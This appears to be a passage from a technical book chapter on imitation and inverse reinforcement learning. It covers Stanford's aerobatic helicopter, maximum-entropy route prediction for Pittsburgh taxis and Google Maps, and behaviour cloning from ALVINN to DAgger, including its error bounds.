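Taking the average position at each moment would not recover the intended flight. If one flip runs half a second behind another, the helicopter may be upright in one recording and upside down in the other, and the average of the two is meaningless. Even with perfect timing, an average of several possible flights need not be a possible flight. The system therefore treats the intended trajectory, z, as a hidden quantity that meets two conditions:

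z(t + 1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + d(j) + noise

The first condition ties the trajectory to the physics through the crude model, f, and a correction, b(t), for errors the model makes consistently at that point in the manoeuvre. The second condition describes each recording. The measurement at step j, y(j), is the intended state at the matching moment τ(j), plus a slow drift in position, d(j), and random error from the pilot and the sensors.

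The timing and the trajectory each depend on the other, so the algorithm alternates between estimating them. It starts with a guess at the timing and finds the most likely trajectory using a Kalman smoother, a standard tool for reconstructing a path from noisy measurements. It then realigns each recording with that trajectory using dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition, where people say the same word at different speeds. The hidden trajectory has twice as many steps as an average recording, and each recorded step may advance one, two or three steps along it, depending on how fast Oku was flying. The algorithm repeats both calculations until the estimates stop changing.

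The researchers also gave the algorithm the kind of advice an instructor gives a beginner. They specified that flips, rolls and tic-tocs should stay in one place, and that loops should lie in a vertical plane. The algorithm treats each piece of advice as another noisy measurement, because no helicopter can flip perfectly on the spot.

Once the recordings are aligned, the system also uses them to improve its model of the helicopter's dynamics. It refits the model for each moment of the manoeuvre, giving most weight to data from about the same moment in every run and only about a third as much to data from one or two seconds away. The refitted model captures airflow effects that the crude model misses, because the air behaves similarly each time the helicopter reaches the same point.

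The last component is a controller that penalises deviation from the inferred trajectory. Twenty times a second, it calculates the best controls for the next two seconds, starting from the helicopter's actual position. After each flight, the researchers can add the new data to the model and try again.

Abbeel and colleagues call the inference step "learning a reward function", but its output is a trajectory. People chose the reward, including how heavily to penalise each kind of deviation. A fairly wide range of choices worked, probably because the helicopter could fly the inferred path almost exactly. With handwritten paths, the controller had to trade one unavoidable error against another, so the size of each penalty mattered much more. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng rejected following a recorded path on a motorway because the traffic is different every time. An airshow is the same each time apart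 from the wind, so a path can stand in for the goal.

### Flight results

The researchers could now teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. It flew the tic-toc successfully on its first attempt. In rolls on the spot, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, half as much as with the 2006 controller, and it used less thrust. It also flew two complete airshows, each a rapid sequence of about a dozen manoeuvres. Its typical position error was 3.29 metres on the first attempt at one of these airshows, and adding data from its own flights to the model reduced this to 1.75 metres.

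The controller's plotted flights follow the target more consistently than Oku's do, and Oku agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations. Oremus (2008), in *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation*, reports him saying that it flew more smoothly and consistently than he could. This is good evidence of precision but weaker evidence of quality in any wider sense, because the target came from Oku's own flights and the researchers had defined "flying well" as whatever an expert pilot does at an airshow.

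Pilots often consider "chaos" the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre. The helicopter flips repeatedly on the spot while spinning about its vertical axis, typically at more than 300 degrees a second. The Stanford helicopter learned it from demonstrations of ordinary flips. The researchers rewrote the controller so that it followed only the tilt of the rotor and ignored which way the nose pointed. The helicopter could then flip while spinning at any fixed rate, and the researchers chose 320 degrees a second.

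Another correction was needed because the controls stay fixed for a twentieth of a second at a time, and the helicopter turns 16 degrees in that interval. The software rotates each command by half that angle so that, on average, it acts in the right direction. The flip came from the demonstrations, but engineers who understood the geometry of the manoeuvre added the corrections.

### How the helicopter outflew its pilot

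Part of the improvement came from averaging out errors. If five flights each miss the intended position by about 2 metres in unrelated directions, their average misses by about 2/√5, or 0.9 metres. In the inferred trajectory, the loops came out rounder than in any typical demonstration, although nobody had specified that loops should be round. Averaging does not remove an error that the pilot makes every time. If Oku had always drifted north during a flip, only the advice to stay in one place could have corrected it.

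The helicopter also followed its target more precisely than a person can. The 2006 funnels were already more accurate than an expert's, and their path was a circle specified by hand, without any averaging. Practice also helped because each flight improved the model of the dynamics.

Autorotation, or landing with the engine off, shows another advantage. The pilot glides down while the passing air keeps the rotor turning, then uses the energy stored in the rotor to land softly. For the final pull-up, the researchers slowed down Oku's best demonstration. Oku judges height well and likes to come in fast, but the helicopter measured its rotor speed more accurately than he could, so it needed less forward speed in reserve. Its safest landing therefore differed from his. The helicopter landed 25 times without damage.

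*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far averaging can go by training a small language model on statements by simulated experts about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, because the experts' right answers coincided while their wrong ones were scattered over many alternatives. This worked only when the model always gave its most probable answer. When it chose answers in proportion to their probability, as a faithful copy of the experts would, it was about as accurate as a single expert. The effect also depends on the experts making independent errors, and Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share the same misconceptions.

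Other methods outperform the demonstrator without treating all demonstrations as equally good. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate how skilled each person is at each part of a task and learn mainly from the skilled parts. Their method beat competing methods in 21 of 23 tests, which included robot control and chess, and could outperform the best demonstrator. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) describes a method that adds increasing amounts of noise to imitated behaviour, assumes that noisier runs are worse, and infers a reward from the resulting ranking. That reward can favour behaviour better than anything the person demonstrated.

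### What people still supplied

The helicopter's skill was therefore not limited to its teacher's, but it depended more on people in other ways. Engineers chose the variables describing its state and the form of the dynamics model. They selected the five good runs out of ten, added the advice about planes and positions, and set the penalties. They also decided when the helicopter had learned a manoeuvre, since the procedure ends when "flight performance is satisfactory" and nothing in the system defines satisfactory.

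Each new manoeuvre normally needed new demonstrations, although the manoeuvre called "chaos" was an exception. Abbeel and colleagues argue that a planner could string together manoeuvres from a library to fly a mission, so the mission would not need its own demonstration. Somebody would still have to fill the library and give the planner its mission.

The researchers had no formal guarantee that the controller would cope with changes in the engine, the air or the helicopter's weight. They relied on a long record of successful flights, and observed that this is also the only guarantee anyone has for a human pilot. They still kept a safety pilot, who had to hold down a switch on the transmitter for the computer's commands to reach the helicopter.

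The helicopter could not sense wind, so a sudden gust could throw it off, and it relied on ground cameras to track its position. Oremus describes a 2008 flight on which shifting clouds made the tracking camera lose sight of the helicopter. The computer beeped, and the researchers took back control and landed it by hand.

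## Pittsburgh taxis and Google Maps

The feature-matching method that Stanford adapted for its helicopter produces a set of policies, and somebody has to choose among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh removed that choice in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), with a rule that gives every possible behaviour a probability. They used it to predict the routes of local taxi drivers. Google later extended the method to the world's road network.

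### The least committed distribution

Suppose a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* that a very odd model could match both totals. In that model, the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

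A smaller invented example shows how to choose between models that match. Three routes join the same two places and differ only in crossing no bridge, one bridge or two. Over 100 trips, drivers cross 42 bridges in all. The learner has only this total, because a real network has far more routes than recorded trips, and counting how often drivers take each one would be hopeless. At least three sets of predictions fit:

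| Trips with no bridge | Trips with one bridge | Trips with two bridges | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 0 | 21 | 0.51 |
| 58 | 42 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 67 | 24 | 9 | 0.83 |

The first two rule out a route altogether, although nothing in the total of 42 justifies that. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σ P(r) log P(r)

where the sum runs over all routes r. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the evidence. Up to rounding, that is the last row.

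The general solution takes a few lines of calculus. Let f(r) be the list of feature totals on route r. We want the highest H for which the average of f(r) equals the drivers' average and the probabilities add up to one. Attach a multiplier to each of these conditions, w for the features and c for the sum, and set the derivative with respect to each P(r) to zero:

−log P(r) − 1 + w · f(r) + c = 0

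Rearranging gives

P(r) = exp(w · f(r)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(w · f(r)) over all routes. The multipliers w turn out to be the reward weights, and w · f(r) is the reward of the route. This is the exponential form of noisy rationality, applied to whole routes with β = 1. Here it follows from a rule for handling ignorance, with no theory of how drivers make mistakes.

In the example, if each bridge contributes −1 to the reward and the rest of the trip contributes −10, the routes with zero, one and two bridges have rewards of −10, −11 and −12. The exponentials of these rewards are in the ratio 1 to 0.37 to 0.14, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each reduction of 1 in reward makes a route about 2.7 times less likely.

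### Finding the weights

The weights that solve the entropy problem also make the recorded routes as probable as possible, so the learner can search for them by climbing the log-probability of the data. The slope is simple:

gradient = observed feature totals − expected feature totals

With no penalty for bridges, the model predicts that drivers will split evenly between the three routes and cross 100 bridges in 100 trips. The drivers actually crossed 42, so the gradient is −58 and the learner raises the penalty. At a penalty of 2 per bridge, the model predicts about 15 crossings, which is too few, so the learner lowers it. The predicted and actual totals match at a penalty of about 1. When each action has only one possible outcome, as a turn at a junction nearly always does, the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a second-best answer.

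Calculating the expected totals is the hard part, since the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making two passes over the map. The backward pass starts at the destination, which gets a weight of 1, and works outwards. The weight of each earlier place s is

Z(s) = Σ exp(R(s, a)) × Z(s′)

where the sum runs over the roads a that leave s, and s′ is the place each one leads to. Once the calculation settles, Z(s) is the total of exp(reward) over every route from s to the destination. The probability of taking a particular road is its share of that total. The forward pass then starts at the origin with a probability of 1 and divides it among the roads at each junction according to these shares. Adding up the results gives the expected number of times a driver uses each road, and therefore the expected miles of interstate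 and the expected number of bridges.

### Whole routes or one junction at a time

Ziebart and colleagues use three equally good routes from A to B to show what is distinctive about this calculation. Route 3 is separate from the start, while routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and fork later. Suppose every route has a total reward of −10, with −4 on the shared road and −6 on each branch. In the backward pass, the fork has a weight of 2 × exp(−6), because two branches leave it. At A, the shared road therefore has a weight of 2 × exp(−10), and route 3 has a weight of exp(−10). Two-thirds of drivers take the shared road and divide equally at the fork, so each route gets a third of the traffic.

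Bayesian IRL, the method of Ramachandran and Amir, gives a different answer. It multiplies each possible reward's prior probability by the probability of the recorded actions under that reward. This gives each plausible reward a probability, which preserves the learner's uncertainty. Because the method assumes that every later choice is perfect, it counts only the best continuation from A. That continuation has a cost of 10 either way, so the method predicts that half the drivers take route 3 and a quarter take each of routes 1 and 2.

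The junction-by-junction model can make a worse route more probable than a better one. If route 1 improves slightly, to a cost of 9.8, it still gets only 30 per cent of the traffic, compared with 45 per cent for route 3. In the maximum-entropy model, the best route is always the most probable.

An even split isn't always the better prediction, though. If routes 1 and 2 separate only for the last hundred metres, a driver may well think of them as one option, and then a split of 50, 25 and 25 per cent is closer to the truth. Transport researchers have long corrected their models for overlapping routes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of the two traditions, explains that transport researchers' recursive logit model gives the same probabilities as maximum-entropy IRL on a road network.

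In a third method, called maximum-margin planning, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) look for weights that make the demonstrated route better than every alternative by a clear margin, without using probabilities. Ng and Russell did much the same in the grid world. Each step needs only a fast search for the best route. But if a driver takes different routes between the same two places on Monday and Tuesday, no reward can make each clearly better than the other.

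### Predicting the routes of 25 drivers

The researchers put GPS loggers in the cabs of 25 Yellow Cab drivers for about three months. The drivers' experience ranged from one month to 40 years, with a median of nine years. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The map of the Pittsburgh area had more than 300,000 road segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible transitions between them, which served as actions.

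GPS readings came every 6 to 10 seconds and were often slightly off the road. To fit them to the map, the software simulated a large number of vehicles and concentrated on those whose positions best matched the readings. It then split the records into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab had stood still for long enough. This method was imperfect because a taxi letting out a passenger looks much like one waiting at a long red light. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403.

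Each route had 22 features: the miles on each type of road, in each speed band and on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The researchers assumed that a left turn or a mile of side street has the same weight wherever the driver is going, so trips to thousands of destinations could all contribute to one set of weights. To make the computation faster, they compared each recorded route only with other reasonably good ones.

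Given the start and end of a trip, each method had to predict the route:

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by estimated time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Junction-by-junction choice, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Junction-by-junction choice, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
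| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-entropy model beat the fastest-route prediction by 6.4 percentage points. Most of that gain came from learning the drivers' preferences at all, because the junction-by-junction model used the same features and scored only about one point lower. The two models differed more in the probabilities they assigned, with the maximum-entropy model giving the routes that drivers took nearly three times as much probability on average.

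The learned costs are easy to interpret once their scale is fixed, but the driving data don't determine that scale. Ziebart and colleagues expressed the costs in seconds by setting interstate driving at 65 miles an hour. Each extra road segment then added a fixed 1.4 seconds to the cost for its length and type, which discourages routes made up of many short streets.

Drivers often don't take the fastest route. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites an earlier study in which only 35 per cent of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest, according to commercial software. Ziebart and colleagues also asked 21 students in Pittsburgh to choose between seven routes for a familiar trip. No route got more than eight votes under any conditions, and across all the trips in the survey, 15 of the students changed their choice with the time of day or the weather.

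The researchers therefore added the time of day, the day of the week, traffic reports and a separate adjustment for each road segment. This version matched 82.6 per cent of the distance, against 72.5 per cent for the fastest route. It also trained on 80 per cent of the trips instead of 20, so its improvement over the earlier version can't be attributed to the extra features alone.

One test compared inferring a reward with copying actions as ways to predict a driver's next turn when the destination is known. A simple copying method looked up what drivers had done before at the same junction on the way to the same area. It was right 85.8 per cent of the time when the whole city counted as one area. Accuracy fell to 59.3 per cent with four million areas, which specify the destination more precisely, because hardly any past trips matched. Predictions from the inferred reward were right 91.0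 per cent of the time with the exact destination, and 93.2 per cent with traffic and time of day included.

Ziebart and colleagues hoped to recommend taxi drivers' routes to other people because the drivers know their city well. They acknowledge that the quality of a recommendation is hard to assess, so they tested predictions instead.

### From one city to the whole map

Google's road network has about 200 million states, several hundred times as many as Pittsburgh's. The features of a map this large don't all fit into a processor's fast memory. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) trained on 110 million routes and tested on 10 million, all from a two-week period.

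Inferring a reward still took less computation than learning a policy. A policy has to give a turn for every combination of position and destination, so it needs about 200 million times as many numbers as a list of rewards for each road. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes how the service uses the result. Google calculates the reward of every road once, stores it, and runs an ordinary fast search over the stored values whenever somebody asks for directions.

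The researchers made training manageable in several ways. First, they divided the world into regions, assigned each trip to one region, and trained a separate model for each region. A region must include at least a whole metropolitan area, because the learner has to compare each trip with all its reasonable alternatives. Separate models can also capture local preferences. A model trained in Barcelona was 9.1 per cent less accurate in Syracuse than Syracuse's own model.

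They also compressed the map. The software stores the roads leaving each junction in a table whose width depends on the junction with the most roads, so most of the table is empty. Splitting a few large junctions into several small ones makes the table narrower without losing information. Where a road has only one continuation, the software merges the two segments and adds up their features. Together, these changes made training 2.7 times as fast and had almost no effect on accuracy.

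Barnes and colleagues' main new idea was a planner called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning. The full backward pass is slow because weights have to spread across the map from the destination, one segment at a time. It can also fail, because longer routes are individually less probable but more numerous, and if the penalty for each segment is too small, their combined weight grows without limit. If every junction offers three ways on, each extra segment roughly triples the number of routes, so the sum stays finite only if the penalty per segment is more than log 3, or about 1.1.

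The new planner first runs a standard search for the best route to the destination from every point, then runs the backward calculation for only H steps. Starting from points along the demonstrated route, it spreads probability over alternative roads for the next H segments, then follows the single best route. H controls how much computation this takes. At its extreme values, the planner reduces to the older methods: maximum-entropy IRL with no limit on H, Bayesian IRL's model of choice with H = 1, and maximum-margin planning with H = 0.

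The best setting in the tests was H = 10, which also trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too, weighing the next few streets carefully and the rest of the trip roughly. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for that. With the best reward model, the new planner matched 50.3 per cent of driving routes exactly, compared with 50.07 per cent for maximum entropy. In an earlier version of the paper, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) give p-values of 0.051 for the driving improvement and 0.122 for the improvement on two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters. They call both significant, but neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05, so the faster training is a better reason to use the method than the gain in accuracy.

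### How much the suggestions improved

A suggested route counted as correct only if it was identical to the one the person took, which was a strict test because the average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and had about 100 road segments. The existing system chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, it matched 42.8 per cent of drives. The new system matched 49.6 per cent, a relative improvement of about 16 per cent. For two-wheelers, the match rate rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, a relative improvement of about 24 per cent, but these figures come from nine test cities because Google did not have worldwide data. The relative improvement for driving ranged from 3 per cent in Sydney to 43 per cent in Kyoto.

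So even after the improvement, about half of all drives differed somewhere from the suggestion. Many of the differences were small, since the suggested and actual routes overlapped by 72 per cent on average, up from 69. No system could match every trip, because people choose different routes. When they split 67, 24 and 9 per cent among three routes, the best single suggestion matches 67 per cent of trips.

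The results from the nine test cities show where the improvement came from. The last four rows all use the new planner, with different kinds of reward:

| Method | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
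| Separate adjustment for each road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and separate adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Learning how people weigh general features of roads added about three points to the driving score. Most of the remaining improvement came from the 360 million adjustments to individual segments. The choice of algorithm mattered much less, as it had in Pittsburgh. Even maximum-margin planning reached 48.5 per cent for driving when it could adjust each segment.

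Google collected the trips from people who were using its navigation. They saw the old system's directions and often followed them, which probably raised that system's score and may have led the new system to copy some of the old one's route choices. The trips are private, so researchers outside Google cannot check how large these effects are. Barnes reports that the new rewards also did well in live experiments with users, but gives no figures.

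### Rewards that correct the map

In Nottingham, Google had marked a useful road as private property because of a large gate, so Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and locals drove straight through. The new system learned a large positive reward for that segment and began to suggest it. In Spokane, it learned a large negative reward for a segment that the map wrongly showed as open to cars.

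Both changes help drivers and spread local knowledge to visitors. But in Nottingham, the map was wrong about which roads people could use, and the algorithm could correct the error only by changing the reward, even though drivers there have no special preference for roads with gates. If the owner started locking the gate, the reward would still favor that route until someone retrained the model or corrected the map.

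Tran and colleagues warn about this in general. A driver who appears to avoid a toll road may dislike the price, but may also have a school deadline, not know about the road, or have lost the GPS signal on it. A flexible reward can combine all of these causes and still predict today's routes well, but it may then be wrong about the effect of a new toll or a road closure. In their review of the field up to August 2026, they found good evidence for planning on large networks, but little from interventions or from moving a learned reward to another network.

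Careful design can keep some of these errors out. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* dealt with road closures by including them as features. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses maximum-entropy IRL to learn how two people drive next to each other. The planner generates possible movements for the next three seconds, and the learner treats the one closest to what the driver did as the driver's choice. The learner scores the candidates using the partner's recorded movements instead of predicted ones, so that prediction errors don't distort the learned weights. With only 900 samples from ten pairs of drivers, the learned preferences carried over to pairs left out of training. The driver's choice had an average rank of 0.898, where 1 is the top candidate and 0.5 is chance.

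### Why route choice suits the method

Navigation meets several conditions for inferring rewards that are hard to meet elsewhere. The map supplies the states, the actions and their outcomes. The user types in the destination, so the learner has to infer only which routes people prefer. People produce demonstrations during ordinary travel, with almost no extra effort or expense. A poor suggestion usually wastes a few minutes, and the driver can ignore it. The learned reward therefore doesn't have to be reliable enough to act on unchecked, as it would in a car that merges by itself.

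The advantage shrinks when the purpose is less clear, as in daily activities, which have no typed-in destination. In preliminary work reported in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart and colleagues tried the same approach on the days of 12,248 people in a national survey. They compared models by how many bits each needed to record a person's day, where fewer bits mean better predictions. Their model needed 118.3 bits, hardly better than the 122.6 for a simple model that predicts each activity from the one before.

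Low stakes for each driver can also add up to high stakes for other people. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers off a congested highway and through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. Recordings of those drivers do not capture the residents' preferences.

The recordings also don't show what the drivers would want if they thought about it. Of the 21 students in the Pittsburgh survey, 11 said they liked driving above the speed limit. A model that matched their routes would favour roads where speeding is easy, whether or not they would defend that choice later. Other drivers take a road out of habit or because they don't know of a better one, and the model would treat each such trip as evidence that they prefer it. Barnes and colleagues accept that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want, even after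 the data is carefully cleaned. To identify those rewards, Google would need other evidence, such as whether people say afterwards that they were glad they took a route.

Rawat and Rust still cite the 2024 paper as their example of IRL on Google Maps data. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), a newer Google study of routing, does not mention IRL and starts from a goal the engineers chose. For six months in ten American cities, on alternate days, Google raised the penalty that its software assigned to about 100 congested road segments in each city. This changed the suggested route on fewer than 2 per cent of trips. Typical speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the targeted segments and by 0.35 per cent over all the roads affected, so people who did not use the app benefited too.

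Learning from records of individual route choices would not have produced this policy, because each driver gains little by avoiding a busy road and most of the benefit goes to others. If drivers would otherwise have taken the busy road, the exact-match measure would count the new suggestions as mistakes. The drivers might well approve of the policy if someone explained it to them. According to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), Google declined to comment on whether it had told the rerouted drivers about the study.

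## Cars and robot arms that copy human actions

Google's map showed where each turn leads, but a camera on a moving vehicle supplies only pixels, and nobody can write down the probability of each possible next image after a turn of the wheel. Behaviour cloning doesn't need those probabilities, so engineers have often used it to teach cars to steer and robot arms to handle objects. Its main weakness, already clear in 1989, is that it learns from skilled people, who rarely demonstrate how to recover from a mistake.

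### A van that learned to steer in five minutes

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version, described in *ALVINN* (1989), on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than on a driver's steering. Each picture was paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network took in a camera picture of about 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range finder, and its 45 steering outputs ranged from sharp left to sharp right. After half an hour of training, the system could follow a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Other groups at the university had needed many months of tuning to reach similar accuracy with conventional software.

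Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on real roads with a person at the wheel. But he saw that the network would also have to learn how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake, and a good driver gives almost no examples of that.

Two years later, Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, simulated the mistakes in software, so the driver only had to demonstrate normal driving. The program made 14 copies of each camera picture and shifted them sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, seven to the left and seven to the right, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of place. It paired each copy with the driver's steering direction, adjusted to correct for the shift.

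Long straight stretches caused another problem, because training on them made the network worse at steering around bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a pool of 200 pictures. Each new picture and its 14 copies replaced the ten on which the network made the smallest errors and five chosen at random. The random replacement gradually removed pictures from moments when the driver had briefly steered the wrong way. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles an hour, the network could steer the van along the same road, including parts not used in training, at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed.

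Shifted pictures did not prepare the network for rare events such as passing cars. A four-minute training drive includes few passing cars, if any, and the network could steer erratically when one appeared. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, Pomerleau (1992) modelled what these events look like and added them to the training data. A network trained this way on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles an hour.

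The pictures also didn't show where the van was supposed to go, so at a fork the 1989 network could favour both branches and swing between them.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned driver makes T = 100 steering decisions on a stretch of road. In situations like those the human driver encountered, the cloned driver chooses wrongly with probability ε = 0.01. Each step on which the car steers wrongly or is off course adds 1 to the penalty, so the maximum penalty is 100.

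If the car recovered at once from every slip, the expected cost would be Tε = 100 × 0.01 = 1. But a slip takes the car to a position the human never visited, where the error rate of 1 per cent no longer applies. The next action may be worse and take the car still further away. In the worst case it never gets back. A slip on the first decision then costs 100, a slip on the second costs 99, and so on, which gives an expected cost of at most

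ε × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 0.01 × 5,050 = 50.5

If the slips are independent, an exact calculation gives about 37, because a second slip adds nothing once the car is lost. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that, in general, a clone's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Here T²ε is 100, the same as getting every step wrong, so the bound guarantees nothing. Doubling the length of the drive doubles Tε but quadruples T²ε.

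### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed to collect the missing examples by letting the learner get into trouble. Their method is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner clones the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task while the software records every situation it reaches. In early rounds the expert may make some of the decisions, so that a poor learner does not fail immediately.
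3. The expert labels each recorded situation with the action they would have taken there.
4. The software adds these labelled situations to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineer keeps the policy that performs best in tests.

The error rate ε is now measured in situations that the learner creates, so it still applies once the learner is in control. With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On an open road u is small, and the bound is close to the 1 in the example above. On a cliff edge one wrong action could spoil the rest of the run, so u is as large as T and the bound is back at T²ε.

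In one test, a person used a joystick to teach a program to drive in a racing game, Super Tux Kart. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program no longer fell off the track. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. In another test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Software can therefore replace a human expert when a slower or better-informed program already does the task well, but most household and driving tasks have no such program.

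DAgger needs an expert on call to label the pictures. ALVINN processed 25 pictures a second, so labelling every picture from a ten-minute drive would mean giving 15,000 steering directions. People also find it hard to steer well when the car does not respond to them, and collecting the pictures requires letting a half-trained policy control a real vehicle.

Learning from interventions takes less human effort. In HG-DAgger, a DAgger variant by Kelly and colleagues (2019), the learner drives until the person takes over, and only the person's actions while in control are added to the training data. The person labels only the difficult moments, and does so while steering a car that responds normally. Spencer and colleagues (2020) also learned from the periods without intervention, which they treated as a sign that the learner's driving was good enough. This is risky if the supervisor is inattentive,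 because errors the supervisor misses are then treated as acceptable driving.

A person still has to watch the whole drive, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Failure* that this level of oversight gets harder to maintain as robots are used for more tasks and in more places. Adversarial imitation trains on the learner's own runs without anyone having to label them. It adjusts the learner until a second network cannot tell the learner's runs from the person's, but the learner needs a great deal of practice.

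### Copying a correlate of the action

A clone can also fail because it predicts the expert's actions from the wrong evidence. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), who named this problem causal confusion, give the example of a car whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the clone learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. A clone that cannot see the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to rely on seeing the pedestrian.

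More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the light and the braking coincide in all of them. DAgger helps because when the clone drives towards a pedestrian with the light off, the expert labels that situation "brake", so the light and the braking no longer always coincide. De Haan and colleagues suggested a remedy that needs less labelling from the expert. They trained one policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, then looked for the right subset, either by asking the expert about a few situations or by running the policy with different subsets and comparing the scores. The first option needs a person to answer questions and the second needs a reward, and plain cloning uses neither.

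In 1989, the driving network ALVINN had an input that indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous picture, and an output that had to indicate the same for the current picture. The answer rarely changes between pictures, so the network could have copied the input and ignored the road. Pomerleau prevented this by giving the input random values early in training, until the network had learned to judge from the picture. This worked because he knew which input could mislead the network, but in a recording of a person at work, any of thousands of cues may be the misleading one.

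### When long tasks really hurt cloning

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given and doesn't cover how many recordings are needed to reach it. Foster and colleagues (2024) instead studied the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Suppose one rule, such as steering towards the centre of the lane, applies at every step. A run of 1,000 steps then contains ten times as many examples of the rule as a run of 100. With the same number of recorded runs, the error per step therefore falls as the runs get longer, and the chance of a departure somewhere in a run stays about the same.

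If that chance is 5 per cent, the clone loses at most 5 per cent of whatever is at stake in the run. When it can lose up to 1 at each step, the limit is 5 for a run of 100 steps and 50 for a run of 1,000, so it grows with T instead of T². If only finishing the job matters, the limit doesn't grow with the length of the run. Foster and colleagues also proved that having an expert on call cannot improve on this in general without further assumptions about the kind of policy.

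The result requires that training make the recorded actions as probable as possible and that the steps share a rule. If the task is a sequence of 100 unrelated moves, a longer run gives no extra examples of any one move, and the quadratic growth can return. The learner must also be able to represent the expert's policy, which robots often cannot do. A two-fingered gripper cannot do everything a hand can, and a fixed camera misses things that a person would lean over to see.

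Espinosa-Dice and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, studied learners that cannot reproduce the expert's actions everywhere. Such a learner will make some mistakes, and the recordings of the expert don't show which are the most serious. For example, a skilled driver may pass between two parked lorries with ten centimetres to spare. A car with coarser steering should go round the block, but the recordings contain no example of that, so the learner has to find out by practising. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues proved that some efficient forms of inverse reinforcement learning, which combine demonstrations with practice, avoid compounding errors if the learner's family of policies is rich enough to keep improving. They recommend practising from situations the learner can reach by driving competently itself, as well as from those the expert visited.

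Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied how much cloning alone loses in this situation. They compared the clone's error with that of the best policy the learner could represent, and proved that for any method that fits one action at a time, the ratio between the two can grow in proportion to the length of the run. Other methods avoid this growth in principle, but under standard assumptions about what computers can do efficiently, no fast algorithm can avoid it entirely, even for a simple family of models.

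Robot arms add a further difficulty because they move continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors in copying continuous movements can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert moves smoothly and small disturbances die away by themselves. The proof applies to clones that respond smoothly to the present state alone, so it does not cover the many recent robot policies that commit to several actions at a time.

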